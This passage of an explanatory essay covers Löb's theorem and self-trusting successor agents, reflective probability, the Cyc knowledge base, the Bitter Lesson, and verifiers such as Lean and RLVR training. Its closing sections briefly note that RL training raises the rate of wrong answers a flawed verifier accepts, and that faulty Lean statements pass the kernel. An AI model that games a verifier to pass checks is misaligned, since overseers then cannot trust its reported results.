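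One family of theories, named after Kripke and Solomon Feferman, drops Necessitation. As the argument above shows, a theory that keeps Factivity proves both λ and that λ is not true, so accepting the theory means accepting a sentence that is untrue according to the theory. The other family, named after Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard, drops Factivity. Its main theory is consistent but *ω-inconsistent*, which means that for some property it proves that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for each number, but also proves that some number lacks it, which cannot all hold of the ordinary whole numbers.

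Both families keep the T-schema for sentences that do not contain "true", so an engineer could use either to infer "the steel is sound" from "everything in the survey report is true". They differ only in how they treat sentences about truth.

### Löb's theorem

Provability might look like a good substitute for truth. Checking a proof is mechanical, so arithmetic can define "provable" for its own sentences without conflicting with Tarski's theorem. An agent that reasons by proof would then ideally be able to say, for every X, "if I can prove X, then X".

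Martin Löb showed in 1955 why it can't. Let S be the sentence "the bridge is safe", and suppose the agent's system proves "if S is provable, then S". The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the derivation line by line, and in words it runs as follows:

1. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then S", because the two are equivalent.
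2. If L is provable, then "L is provable" is provable too, since the system can check the proof.
3. From these two the system could derive S. So if L is provable, S is provable.
4. The agent trusts its proofs about S, so if L is provable, then S.
5. Line 4 is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
6. L is therefore provable, and by line 4, S follows.

The agent has proved that the bridge is safe without looking at the drawings. *Löb's theorem* states that such a system can prove "if X is provable, then X" only when it can prove X anyway. When X is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency.

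Löb's theorem causes no trouble for proofs that the agent already has, because once it has proved S from the drawings, it can assert S. It becomes a problem for proofs that nobody has found yet, as when an agent designs its own successor. Suppose the successor will approve a bridge only after proving it safe. To justify building the successor, the agent has to infer "this design is safe" from "the successor has proved this design safe" for designs that neither has seen. The theorem blocks this inference if the successor uses the same axioms. The agent can justify the inference for a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could trust only one with still weaker axioms. In his 2013 post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky describes this as mathematical strength that decreases with each generation.

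Löb's theorem can also be used to show that two programs will cooperate. Suppose the programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. From the code, each can prove that if their mutual cooperation is provable, they will both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, each can then prove that they will both cooperate, so they do. Ahrenbach cites work of this kind on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

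### Logics that avoid the theorem

Ahrenbach starts from the logician Raymond Smullyan's parallel between a system that proves sentences and a person who believes them. Löb's derivation still works if "the agent believes X" replaces "X is provable", provided that the agent can consider self-referential sentences, believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes every theorem of the logic, and, whenever it believes something, believes that it believes it. The last condition, *positive introspection*, corresponds to line 2.

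The standard logic of belief, KD45, meets these conditions and adds that an agent never believes a contradiction. The agent can therefore infer that if it believed a contradiction, the contradiction would be true, since anything follows from a false assumption. By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction. The problem is even worse in S5, the standard logic of knowledge. It has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, so Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows everything.

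Ahrenbach's two alternative logics replace positive introspection with weaker conditions. In one, an agent believes X only if its beliefs are consistent with its knowing X, while in the other, its knowledge must be consistent with this. He uses a small model to show that Löb's theorem fails. In the model, an agent considers only one situation possible, in which the bridge is unsafe and the agent doesn't believe it is safe. "If I believe it is safe, then it is safe" is trivially true in that situation, so the agent believes this conditional without believing that the bridge is safe.

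The drawback of dropping positive introspection is that an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it, though this seems true of people too. The logics are less successful with knowledge, because they keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true (Factivity) and the rule that it knows every theorem (Necessitation). The Kaplan–Montague argument doesn't use positive introspection, so a sentence that is true exactly when the agent does not know it still leads to a contradiction. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a fixed proof system for arithmetic can't drop positive introspection, because line 2 holds automatically for such systems. Dropping it therefore helps with belief in general, but not with the successor that works by proof.

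### Replacing truth with probability

MIRI's 2013 draft reports a different proposal by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, that a language might be able to contain its own probability function even though it can't contain its own truth predicate. Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop, where the four spent most of their time proving that one version after another could not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they arrived at a version that seemed to work.

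Let P(φ) be the probability that an agent gives to a sentence φ. The agent's language also has a symbol P, so the agent can consider sentences about its own probabilities, such as "0.2 < P('φ') < 0.4". The *reflection principle* connects the two. For every sentence φ of the language, including those that contain P, and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

For instance, if the agent assigns rain a probability of 0.3, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and between any closer pair of fractions on either side of 0.3.

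A stronger principle would have the implication run both ways, but *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a blog post explaining the paper in detail, shows that no probability function satisfies it. If G is a sentence that is true exactly when its probability is below 1, every value of P(G) leads to a contradiction. If P(G) is below 1, the agent is certain of that and therefore certain of G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, the agent is certain that P(G) is below 1, so by the reverse implication P(G) is below 1.

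The four authors proved that the one-way principle can hold. Given any consistent set of axioms that doesn't mention P, there is a function P that gives every axiom probability 1, satisfies the reflection principle and is coherent. Coherence means that weights can be assigned to all the consistent ways things could be so that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the total weight of those in which φ holds.

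### A sentence with a probability below 30%

Yudkowsky illustrates the result with the sentence W, "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%", which is true if and only if P('W') < 0.3.

Let W be the sentence "the agent's probability for W is below 0.3", and suppose the agent gives W a probability of 0.29. By the reflection principle, with a = 0.28 and b = 0.295, it is certain that its probability for W is below 0.3. It is therefore certain of W, so the probability must be 1, which contradicts 0.29. Now suppose it gives W a probability of 0.31. Then it is certain that its probability is above 0.3, and therefore that W is false, so the probability must be 0, which contradicts 0.31. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.3.

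If the agent gives W a probability of exactly 0.3, the principle makes it certain that this probability lies between any two fractions on either side of 0.3, such as 0.2999 and 0.30001. It doesn't make the agent certain which side of 0.3 the value is on, so the agent can give a 30% chance to the value being slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance to it being at 0.3 or slightly above. W is true only if the value is below 0.3, so the probability of W is 0.3, as required. These slight differences are smaller than any fraction the agent can name. Seen from outside, the probability is exactly 0.3, so W is false, but the agent can't work this out.

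Practical situations can have the same structure. Campbell-Moore, adapting an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, describes an employee, Alice, whose insecure boss will promote her only if she doesn't seem confident of getting the promotion. Alice can't hide how confident she is, so she will be promoted if and only if she thinks her probability of promotion is below one half. An agent whose plans other people can predict might often face questions like this.

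### Why the proof gives no algorithm

The proof starts with any candidate function and describes it completely by listing every true statement of the form a < P('φ') < b. It then considers all the coherent functions that are certain of that description. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one function is certain of its own description. A simpler fixed-point theorem shows that if someone crumples a copy of a map and drops it onto the original, at least one point of the copy lies directly above the matching point of the original. The theorem doesn't give the point's location.

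A better proof would not remove the difficulty. According to *Inductive Coherence* (2016), no algorithm can compute a coherent probability function, because such a function gives probability 1 to every theorem, including "this program outputs 7" for every program that does output 7. The agent would have to be certain of the result of each calculation before doing it.

At best, one could hope for an approximation that improves over time. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) constructs a probability function that is computable in the limit, over a language that includes arithmetic. This means a program can keep revising its estimates so that they eventually settle, but nobody can tell in general when an estimate has stopped changing. The construction weakens the usual conditions on probability functions to avoid an immediate clash with Tarski's theorem. Logical induction, which Demski wanted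 to use for training language models, also approximates gradually.

### The missing direction

One reader of Yudkowsky's post doubted that the reflection principle achieved much. The T-schema consists of two implications, "if X, then X is true" and "if X is true, then X", and the principle looked to this reader like only the first. The reader asked what would stop someone from satisfying it trivially by giving probability 1 to every statement about probabilities.

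One of the authors replied that coherence rules this out, since a coherent agent can't be certain both that its probability for rain is above 0.5 and that it is below 0.5. A version of the other direction also follows from the principle:

if P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To see why, suppose P(φ) lay outside the range from a to b. It would then lie in some interval that doesn't overlap that range. The agent would be certain that P(φ) lies in that interval, so it would assign zero probability to P(φ) lying between a and b.

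The two directions don't quite match, because one has "<" where the other has "≤". As a result, the sentence G has probability 1, yet the agent is certain that its probability is below 1. The author accepted this mismatch as a minor drawback and compared it to programming, where he never relies on two decimal numbers being exactly equal. That seems reasonable to me as far as accuracy goes, because an error smaller than any positive fraction is too small to matter in engineering.

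The remaining problems are more serious. Another reader described a choice between option A, which pays 10 if a certain sentence is false and nothing if it is true, and option B, which always pays 5. The sentence is built like W, with 0.1 in place of 0.3, so its probability is 0.1. Option A is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the agent should take it. But suppose the agent is already certain that it will take B, and evaluates each option by assuming that it takes that option. The principle does not restrict what the agent believes on the assumption that it takes A, so it may give the sentence a probability above one half. A would then look worth less than 5, and the agent would take B, as it expected. A second reader reported similar problems with other examples.

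The result doesn't remove the obstacle for successors either. The walkthrough explains that a function that satisfies the reflection principle can't give probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the principle, because a contradiction would follow. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that the problem was still open, and that solving it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent.

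### How easily such axioms become inconsistent

Christiano and his co-authors showed that a suitable function exists. Cieśliński and colleagues instead ask which axioms an agent could use to reason about its own probabilities. Their basic system has the usual laws of probability and a form of Necessitation, which gives probability 1 to whatever the system proves. It is *type-free*, meaning that its probabilities apply to all sentences, including those about probability. The system is consistent, and all its theorems are true on a standard interpretation.

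But very little can be added to it without contradiction. Suppose we add positive introspection for certainty, the principle that if X has probability 1, then "X has probability 1" also has probability 1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence M that is true exactly when M does not have probability 1. If M had probability 1, then by introspection "M has probability 1" would also have probability 1. But that statement is equivalent to the negation of M, so M would have probability 0. This is impossible, so M does not have probability 1, which makes M true. The system has now proved M, so by Necessitation M has probability 1, which is a contradiction.

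Several other plausible axioms fail in a similar way:

- If the probability of X is below 1, the agent is certain that it is below 1.
- If the system proves X, then X has probability 1. This is the rule of Necessitation turned into a statement that the system itself asserts.
- Given that the agent's own present probability for X is a, the probability of X is a. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had called this uncontroversial.

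The paper identifies one introspection principle that is safe to add: if an agent is certain that it is certain of X, then it is certain of X. It also considers an axiom that extends the ordinary addition rule to infinitely many cases, which many mathematicians take for granted. Adding this axiom makes the system ω-inconsistent, though still consistent, and the paper describes this as almost as bad as inconsistency.

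This is consistent with the 2013 theorem, because the reflection principle avoids exact values and the function that satisfies it can't be certain that it does. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that a principle may be true of an agent even though the agent can't have it as an axiom, since the contradiction over M arises only when Necessitation is applied to what has been proved using introspection. So designers might build an agent with accurate views about its own probabilities, but they couldn't also give it the general assurance that those views are accurate.

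### Which tasks need a full truth predicate

Arithmetic can define many partial truth predicates in its own language, and these are enough for much of what people want from a truth predicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as the simplest case a formula that applies to exactly the true equations between numerals, such as "4 = 4". More generally, for any fixed limit on how many times a sentence switches between "for every" and "there is", arithmetic can define truth for all sentences within that limit. The diagonal lemma still produces a liar sentence for such a predicate, but this sentence lies just beyond the limit. The predicate therefore does not apply to it, which makes the sentence true without contradiction.

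A fairly low limit covers most engineering questions. "This program never divides by zero" needs one "for every", followed by a claim a computer can check case by case. "Every request eventually gets a reply" needs a "for every" and a "there is". The claim that a bridge design keeps every part below its stress limit under every load on a list is no more complicated.

A truth predicate for a weaker language is also enough to state the general rules that Yudkowsky's isolated AI needs about its beliefs on weather, doors and roads. An agent with such a predicate can prove that a simpler component, such as a program that reasons only in Peano arithmetic, never proves anything false. Designers can supply such a predicate without solving the liar paradox.

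A language's own full truth predicate is needed to generalise without any limit on level. An agent might want to say that some of its beliefs are false, and mean this to cover its beliefs about which beliefs are false. Two agents of equal standing, like Ana and Ben, might each want to judge everything the other writes. Kripke's predicate handles most of these cases but leaves some sentences without a truth value.

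A full truth predicate wouldn't solve the problem of the successor of equal strength, though that problem looks like the best reason to want one. Löb's theorem concerns provability, not truth, so it applies however good the agent's account of truth is. An agent that wants such a successor has to rely on something short of a general proof, such as how often the successor's answers have been true on problems with known solutions. For problems about bridges or weather, a truth predicate for a weaker language is enough to keep that record.

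## Storing true statements by hand

Someone has to decide which statements belong in a record of truths, and the most direct method is for people to type them in. A statement then counts as true for the system if it is in the store, or if it follows from the store by fixed rules. If K is the store, a sentence φ counts as true when

K ⊢ φ,

which means that φ is derivable from K. A false entry therefore counts as true, along with everything that follows from it, while a true statement that nobody entered may not count at all. Designers also have to decide what a missing statement means. A railway timetable lists every train, so if a train isn't in it, the train doesn't run. No store of medical facts is ever complete, so there a missing statement should mean "unknown".

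### Writing down what everyone knows

The best-known attempt is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas and later continued at his company, Cycorp. He wanted to record common knowledge that people don't bother to write down. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) includes the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table isn't a table.

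Cyc's staff found such facts by reading ordinary texts and asking what the writer had taken for granted. In *Douglas Lenat*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lenat describes a text in which a man robs a bank and then gets 20 years in prison. The reader has to fill in the arrest, the trial and the verdict.

Lenat thought that software could not learn language without this background. In "the police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. He argued that statistics about which words occur together can't settle such cases, but that a system can settle them easily if it knows a few things about police and demonstrators.

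### An assertion and a step of inference

Each entry in Cyc is an *assertion*. According to Cycorp's *Assertion*, it consists of a sentence in a formal language called CycL, a truth value, and a context in which the sentence has that truth value. Cycorp gives a formula about clouds as an example, and part of it is equivalent to this rule:

`(#$implies (#$isa ?C #$Cloud) (#$physicalStructuralAttributes ?C #$Puffy))`

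Here ?C is a variable and #$ marks a name in Cyc's vocabulary, so the rule means that if something is a cloud, it is puffy. If someone enters `(#$isa #$Cloud17 #$Cloud)`, the inference program matches this with the first half of the rule, replaces ?C with Cloud17, and derives that Cloud17 is puffy. It can then use that conclusion in the next step.

Cyc treats most assertions as true only by default. When they lead to conflicting conclusions, the program collects the arguments on each side and compares them. Cyc's staff originally gave each assertion a numerical degree of certainty, such as 0.99982. But nobody knew the figures that precisely, and people who built such systems ended up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. The staff later replaced most of the numbers with statements such as "assertion A is less likely than assertion B".

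General rules keep the store small. By 1995, Cyc contained about a thousand occupations, which make roughly a million pairs. Instead of entering a statement such as "doctors are rarely plumbers" for every pair, the staff wrote one rule that two occupations are more or less unrelated unless one is a kind of the other. They then added about a thousand statements such as "surgeons are doctors".

A program can't work out everything that follows from a million assertions. Lenat's team gave up the guarantee that Cyc would find every consequence, in return for speed and a richer language. So in practice, Cyc treats a statement as true only if it finds an argument for it in the time available.

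### Why Cyc gave up a single consistent store

At first, the staff put all assertions into one pool and tried to word each so that it would be true in every situation. This was difficult, since even "you can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" is false in total darkness and during heart surgery. They therefore divided the pool into contexts called *microtheories*. Cycorp's *Microtheory* defines one as a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions. Each assertion belongs to exactly one microtheory, though the same sentence can appear in several.

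Microtheories can also hold fiction, and Lenat mentions one in which vampires prowl the night. Suppose someone enters these two statements:

- Count Dracula is a vampire.
- There are no vampires.

If a program stores "Dracula is a vampire" and "vampires don't exist" together, they contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that an untested bridge is safe. The solution is to store them in separate contexts, called microtheories, with the first statement in one for Bram Stoker's novel and the second in one for the real world. A user who asks whether Dracula is a vampire then has to specify the context, and gets "yes" for the novel and "no" for the real world. Both microtheories can still use rules from a more general one, such as the rule that people have to be awake to eat. The program could then work out that Dracula is awake when he bites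 someone, provided the novel's microtheory counts vampires as people and biting as eating.

The program can also import an assertion from one context into another, but it must include any assumptions that the two don't share. If it imported the assertion about noses into the context of a dark cellar, it would add the condition "if there is enough light", so the assertion would have no effect there.

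Conflicting scientific theories need the same treatment. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) points out that physics advanced for decades with inconsistent wave and particle models of light. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a large store needed to be consistent only within each region, and that a program that met a contradiction should back up a little and continue. Foxvog (2026), who wrote a book chapter on Cyc, explains in a mailing-list post that Cyc keeps conflicting theories in separate microtheories so that users can choose which to apply to a problem.

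Microtheories remove the contradiction by replacing "true" with "true in this context". But an assertion about the real world has the same format as one about Dracula, and only the people who maintain and use the store can ensure that the real-world microtheory matches the world. They also have to sort the assertions into contexts. Lenat's *The Dimensions of Context-Space* reports that in the first version of contexts, from 1989 to 1991, it took too much effort to import assertions, spell out the assumptions of each context and decide where each assertion belonged.

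### How large the store became

In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum expected to need under a million *frames*, each describing one concept. One estimate was 900,000, based on 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky's figure was 800,000, which assumed that people store four lasting memories an hour for the roughly 200,000 hours until adulthood. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the work would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade.

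By 1995, Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten assertions, after 100 person-years of work. Lenat later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that everyone had underestimated the number of entries needed by a factor of ten. The system needed tens of millions, even when the staff made each one as general as possible. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a history of the project that puts the total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Each assertion therefore cost only about $7, but Cyc needed so many that the total was large.

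### What a hand-kept store does well

The strongest argument for such a store is that people can inspect its reasoning. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors would type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an opening surgeons make in the sac around the heart). Cyc was supposed to list suitable patients and give its chain of reasoning for each. A doctor who disagreed with a choice could look for the step that went wrong.

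Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) compares statistical AI to a police officer who judges people by their appearance, and Cyc to one who investigates and deduces who is guilty. This sales pitch omits that Cyc can reason correctly and still reach a false conclusion if one of its stored statements is false.

A second advantage is exact inference, because strict rules, like those of a formal proof, never lead from true entries to a false conclusion. Rules that hold only by default don't guarantee this. If each of 20 steps is independently right 99% of the time, the probability that all are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

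A few strict rules can still be useful. Lenat describes a working prototype that checked databases for violations of common sense, such as records of employees hired before they were born.

People can also correct one fact at a time. If a laboratory finds that a grade of steel is weaker than the value in its entry, an engineer changes the entry, and every later bridge calculation uses the new figure. But Cyc also saves conclusions it has derived, and by 1995 it had saved millions. After a correction, the program has to find and withdraw any that depended on the old entry.

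### Coverage, brittleness and upkeep

It's hard to predict what a system will need to know. Lenat was once driving behind a rubbish truck when it burst open and scattered bags across the road. He and his wife had to decide at once which to avoid, and they ran over the bags from fast-food restaurants because those probably held only foam packaging and leftovers. A driver may need to know this once in a lifetime, so the people compiling a store could easily leave it out.

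The specialised "expert systems" of the 1980s failed abruptly on problems outside their stored knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a program for diagnosing skin diseases that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. They also describe a milling machine with a hole accidentally drilled through its base plate. Most people would realise that the machine can still cut large parts, though small ones might fall through the hole, but a scheduling program that treats the machine as a single unit could not infer this.

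Cyc's breadth was meant to solve this problem by giving the program more general knowledge to fall back on. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this worked, because Cyc has no record on public benchmarks.

Keeping entries up to date also takes work. In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum listed "who Reagan is" among the things writers could assume their readers knew. The entry "Reagan is the president of the United States" became false in January 1989. A dated context avoids the error, because it will always be true that Reagan was president in 1987, but someone still has to enter his successor. By the time of the interview, about 50 people were working on Cyc full time.

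### McDermott's renaming test

A more fundamental objection is that the program may not understand any of its entries. The AI researcher Drew McDermott made this criticism in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), eight years before Cyc began. He warned against "wishful mnemonics", which are names that describe what programmers hope a piece of code does. For example, naming a procedure UNDERSTAND does not make it able to understand.

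McDermott suggested replacing descriptive names with meaningless ones. In his example, quoted in an essay by Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, the entry IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) looks like knowledge about happiness, but IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073) looks much more dubious. Yudkowsky goes further and replaces every name, so nobody could tell whether the entry was about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

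The rule about clouds then becomes "if something is a G1, it has G2 of kind G3". The program derives the same things as before, because it never used the English meanings. Adding more rules about G1 helps somewhat, since each one excludes some of the things G1 could stand for. But if someone swapped "left" and "right" throughout Cyc, every derivation would still work and nothing inside the program would reveal the change, yet a driver who followed its directions would turn the wrong way.

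The same test applies to the word "true". If the programmers rename Cyc's truth value TRUE as G7, G7 still marks the sentences that the program may use as premises. It labels what the system accepts, which may or may not be true. In the earlier SKY-BLUE example, the wiring to the camera gave the memory cell its meaning. Cyc is connected to the world mainly through the people who type in sentences and read the answers. This is good enough for a doctor who wants a list of patients, because the doctor knows what the words mean.

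### The hope that Cyc would learn by reading

Lenat and Feigenbaum planned for people to enter only a broad initial store of knowledge by hand. The system would then learn by reading, and once it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would do research. After Lenat's earlier discovery programs, AM and Eurisko, stopped producing new ideas, they had concluded that a program that knows little also learns little.

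They argued that the system should eventually learn faster by reading than from entries typed by people, because people add entries at a fairly constant speed, while a reader learns faster the more it already knows. They guessed that the system would need between 20% and 50% of common knowledge, because a listener who keeps failing to recognise familiar concepts is hard to talk to. The first two stages might take about a decade each. Lenat expected that people could teach the finished system much like a pupil, with graded readings and thought-provoking questions.

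The two authors said they had overwhelming evidence that programs need specific knowledge, but only a "moderate basis" for the three stages.

In 1995, Lenat still had very high hopes for the next ten years. But in 2009, *Methods of Rule Acquisition in the TextLearner System*, by Curtis, Baxter and colleagues, described a prototype from a US defence research programme testing whether a system could acquire knowledge from text by itself. When Lenat gave the interview, most of his staff were adding specialised knowledge, for instance about a particular hospital or clogged oil pipes. The history that Tsai quotes concludes that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

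Cyc also depended on a version of the eventual-understanding argument, because its designers specified millions of truths and expected the ability to understand new ones to develop once there were enough. The outcome is evidence against that route but doesn't rule out others. Language models learn from text without a handwritten store to start from, and they now easily work out whether "they" means the police or the demonstrators, so Lenat was wrong that this required hand-coding first. His principle that an ignorant system learns slowly has held up better, since developers give these models trillions of words, far more than any child hears.

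### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error in computers, drew a general conclusion from such cases in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). AI researchers, he wrote, have repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helped at first and satisfied them. Progress then stalled, and a general method that used much more computing power eventually overtook the program. Sutton had argued years earlier that an AI can maintain knowledge only if it can check that knowledge itself.

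Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat those that relied on human understanding of the game. He concludes that designers should build in methods for search and learning, which keep improving as computers get faster, and leave the system to discover the knowledge itself.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had reached almost the opposite conclusion from the evidence of their time. Their strongest example was Dendral, a program that identifies molecules. Topology alone allowed 42,867,912 possible structures for the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, but the number fell to 1 as the programmers added the chemists' knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum accepted that speed alone might be enough for chess, but they listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the field's vain wishes.

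The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that successful learning systems also contain a lot of human design. For example, people designed image-recognition networks to treat an object as the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also thought that a fair comparison should include the cost of computing power. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling argued in *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (2019) that human knowledge has to make up for missing data where data are scarce. Data are plentiful in Go because the rules are known exactly, so a program can play itself millions of times.

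Sutton's lesson seems right about common sense, where text is plentiful and general training has worked better than hand-coding. It applies less well to particular facts. A system cannot learn from general training how strong the soil is under a planned bridge if the only record is last week's survey, so someone has to supply the result.

### Stores that language models consult

People still maintain large collections of facts, and language models can now look things up in them. Volunteers edit Wikidata, a database of statements linked to Wikipedia. In October 2025, the German Wikimedia association opened a search service that makes Wikidata easier for AI systems to use. Google had similarly made Data Commons, its collection of official statistics, easier for AI agents to use in September 2025. Its founder, R. V. Guha, had earlier been one of the main contributors to Cyc.

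*Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes versions of Google's Gemma model trained to write a query to Data Commons, a store of official statistics, next to each statistic in an answer. A program then used the query to fetch the official figure. When the store returned a figure, it was correct about 58% of the time, compared with 5% to 17% for the models' own figures, depending on the version.

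That is a large improvement, but an error rate of about 42% is still high for official statistics. A store can hold the right number and still return a wrong answer if the query specifies a different year, place or quantity from the one the user meant. People maintain the facts here, but a learned system has to identify which fact the question is about.

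## Checking answers with fixed rules

A store of facts can return only what somebody has put into it. A verifier doesn't need a stock of answers, because it applies fixed rules to whatever answer it receives, much as a person can check a completed sudoku without having solved the puzzle. Designers who treat truth as acceptance by a verifier V adopt this rule:

answer y to question x counts as true when V(x, y) = 1,

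where V outputs 1 to accept and 0 to reject. How well this works as a substitute for truth depends on V. Programs that check mathematical proofs almost never accept a bad one, while a wrong program can pass many software tests.

### A proof checker at work

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program inside it, the *kernel*, checks each proof. Here is a theorem with a two-line proof:

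```
theorem bridge (p q r : Prop) (h1 : p → q) (h2 : q → r) (hp : p) : r :=
  have hq : q := h1 hp
  h2 hq
```

The top line states the theorem that if p implies q (h1), q implies r (h2) and p holds (hp), then r holds. For instance, p could be "the steel is sound", q "the deck can carry 40 tonnes" and r "the lorry can cross".

Lean treats a proof of "p implies q" as a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. In the first line of the proof, h1 takes a proof of p and hp is one, so the kernel confirms that `h1 hp` is a proof of q. The next line passes that proof to h2, which turns it into a proof of r. The theorem's conclusion is r, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the last line were `h1 hq`, the kernel would reject the proof, because h1 takes a proof of p and hq is a proof of q.

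When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion is guaranteed to follow from the assumptions. The kernel has no information about the steel, so it would accept this proof even if the steel had rusted through. The guarantee depends on Lean's axioms and on the kernel having no bugs. Lean also lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing step, so readers have to check that a finished proof doesn't contain it.

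The kernel's rejection of a proof is much weaker evidence that a statement is false than its acceptance is that the statement is true. A statement can be true even if the kernel has rejected every attempted proof so far, because the attempts may contain typing errors or skip steps, and because Gödel showed that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof from a given set of axioms.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

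Mathematicians mostly state problems in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into Lean. Suppose the translator of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, forgets the word "prime":

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ a b : ℕ, a + b = n :=
  ⟨0, n, Nat.zero_add n⟩
```

This theorem states only that every even number above two is the sum of two whole numbers. The proof uses 0 and n, which add up to n, so the kernel correctly accepts it. Only the theorem's name connects it with Goldbach's conjecture, so the name is an example of what McDermott called a wishful mnemonic.

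A careful reader would notice the missing word, but some mistranslations come from Lean's conventions. In Lean's standard library of mathematics, any number divided by zero is zero, so that every division has a result. An author can therefore prove in Lean that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, by choosing x = 0, although no such number exists in ordinary mathematics.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines five widely used collections of Lean problems for faults. Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which a computer could certify 398, for example with a counterexample to the statement. Some theorems had assumptions that nothing could satisfy, so any conclusion follows from them. Such faults distort the scores of theorem-proving systems in both directions, because a system gets a point for proving an empty statement and loses one for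 failing to prove a false statement.

The kernel can't detect a mistranslation, because the original problem is in English. A person or a language model has to compare the two versions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, mentions a system that automatically translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15 of every 100 answers it accepted were wrong. Lean still saves a lot of work, because a person can read a ten-line statement much faster than a 200-page proof.

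### Training a model on a verifier's verdicts

Designers can use a verifier during training as well as afterwards. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries things out and a training program makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) takes the reward from a verifier. One round goes as follows:

1. The language model receives a question and writes several answers, say eight. It chooses words partly at random, so the answers differ.
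2. The verifier checks each one. It may compare the final number with a known solution, run the answer as a program against a set of tests, or send a proof to Lean.
3. Each accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and each rejected answer 0.
4. The training program adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write the accepted answers and less likely to write the others.

The next round uses new questions and the adjusted model. For the last step, many developers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward r with the rest of its group:

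A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes an answer more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. If the verifier accepts two of the eight answers, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted answer then has an A of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each rejected answer has an A of about −0.6. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

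The gains can be large. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 75.85% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. But the formula contains only the verifier's verdicts, so training also makes wrong answers more common if the verifier accepts them.

### AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1

AlphaProof, built by Google DeepMind, learns from whether Lean's kernel accepts its proofs. Translating problems into Lean by hand is slow, so there were too few translated problems to train on. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind adapted its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, and AlphaProof's general training used 80 million problems. Mistranslations do little harm at this stage because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement, and the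 kernel can still check proofs of it. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof trains again on only that problem and variants of it.

In 2024, AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* goes too far in concluding that checking by the kernel completely eliminates "hallucinations", the confident falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. Someone who mistranslates a question can still get a valid proof of a different statement.

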